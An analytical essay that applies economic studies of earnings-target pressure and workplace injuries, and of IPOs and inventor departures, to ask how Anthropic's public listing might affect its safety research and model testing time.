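Even rich companies can face pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel combined those forecasts with injury data from the US workplace safety regulator. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or barely beat a forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, a difference of about 12%.

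The higher injury rates coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This is consistent with managers pushing staff harder and delaying expenses to reach the target. Poor performance alone is a less convincing explanation, because companies that missed their targets did not have the same injury rates. The study shows only a correlation, and companies that barely meet forecasts may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

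This study probably applies best to Anthropic now that it is listed and analysts will publish profit forecasts. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so it would need to save roughly $180 million to raise its quarterly profit by one cent a share before tax. I estimated earlier that it spends about $290 million a quarter on compute for safety research. It could save the $180 million by cutting that spending by about three-fifths, or by cutting its total compute costs by less than 2%.

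Executives have easier ways to meet a profit forecast than making deep cuts to safety research. Heavier workloads may be the greater danger. Engineers hurrying to launch a product before the quarter ends have less time to fix problems that testers find, and this won't be visible in the safety budget.

The effect in Caskey and Ozel's study was stronger where fewer workers belonged to unions and where insurance premiums depended less on companies' injury records. Companies seem less willing to sacrifice safety when someone else can penalize them for it. Safety researchers at frontier labs have some bargaining power because their skills are scarce, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm have much less influence than factory workers.

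Going public could also affect safety research by changing who stays. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein studied American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, comparing those that completed it with those that withdrew. A simple comparison would be misleading, since weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used the Nasdaq's movements in the two months after each filing, because a fall in the market can make a company abandon its offering for reasons that have little to do with its research.

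The companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of their own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from elsewhere, so their total supply of new ideas didn't necessarily shrink.

Anthropic could see similar departures now that its employees can sell shares. Losing experienced people would be particularly harmful where only a few researchers understand how a model's tests or safeguards work. But patents are a poor measure of safety research, and the companies Bernstein studied were far smaller than Anthropic. They also had no AI systems that could take over some of a departing employee's work.

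All three accident studies also measured harms that happen often enough to be counted. A lab can cut its work on catastrophic risks for years without an accident, so the 12% difference in injuries can't be used to estimate the extra danger from AI.

Bernstein's method may apply to AI labs better than the result does. When AI shares fell on the day of the deadline for OpenAI's round in October 2026, some investors reduced their commitments. If market falls like this shrink several labs' rounds for reasons unrelated to their models, researchers could compare those labs' testing times with those of labs that raised the full amount. They would need the labs to publish their original release plans and the number of days testers had with the finished models.
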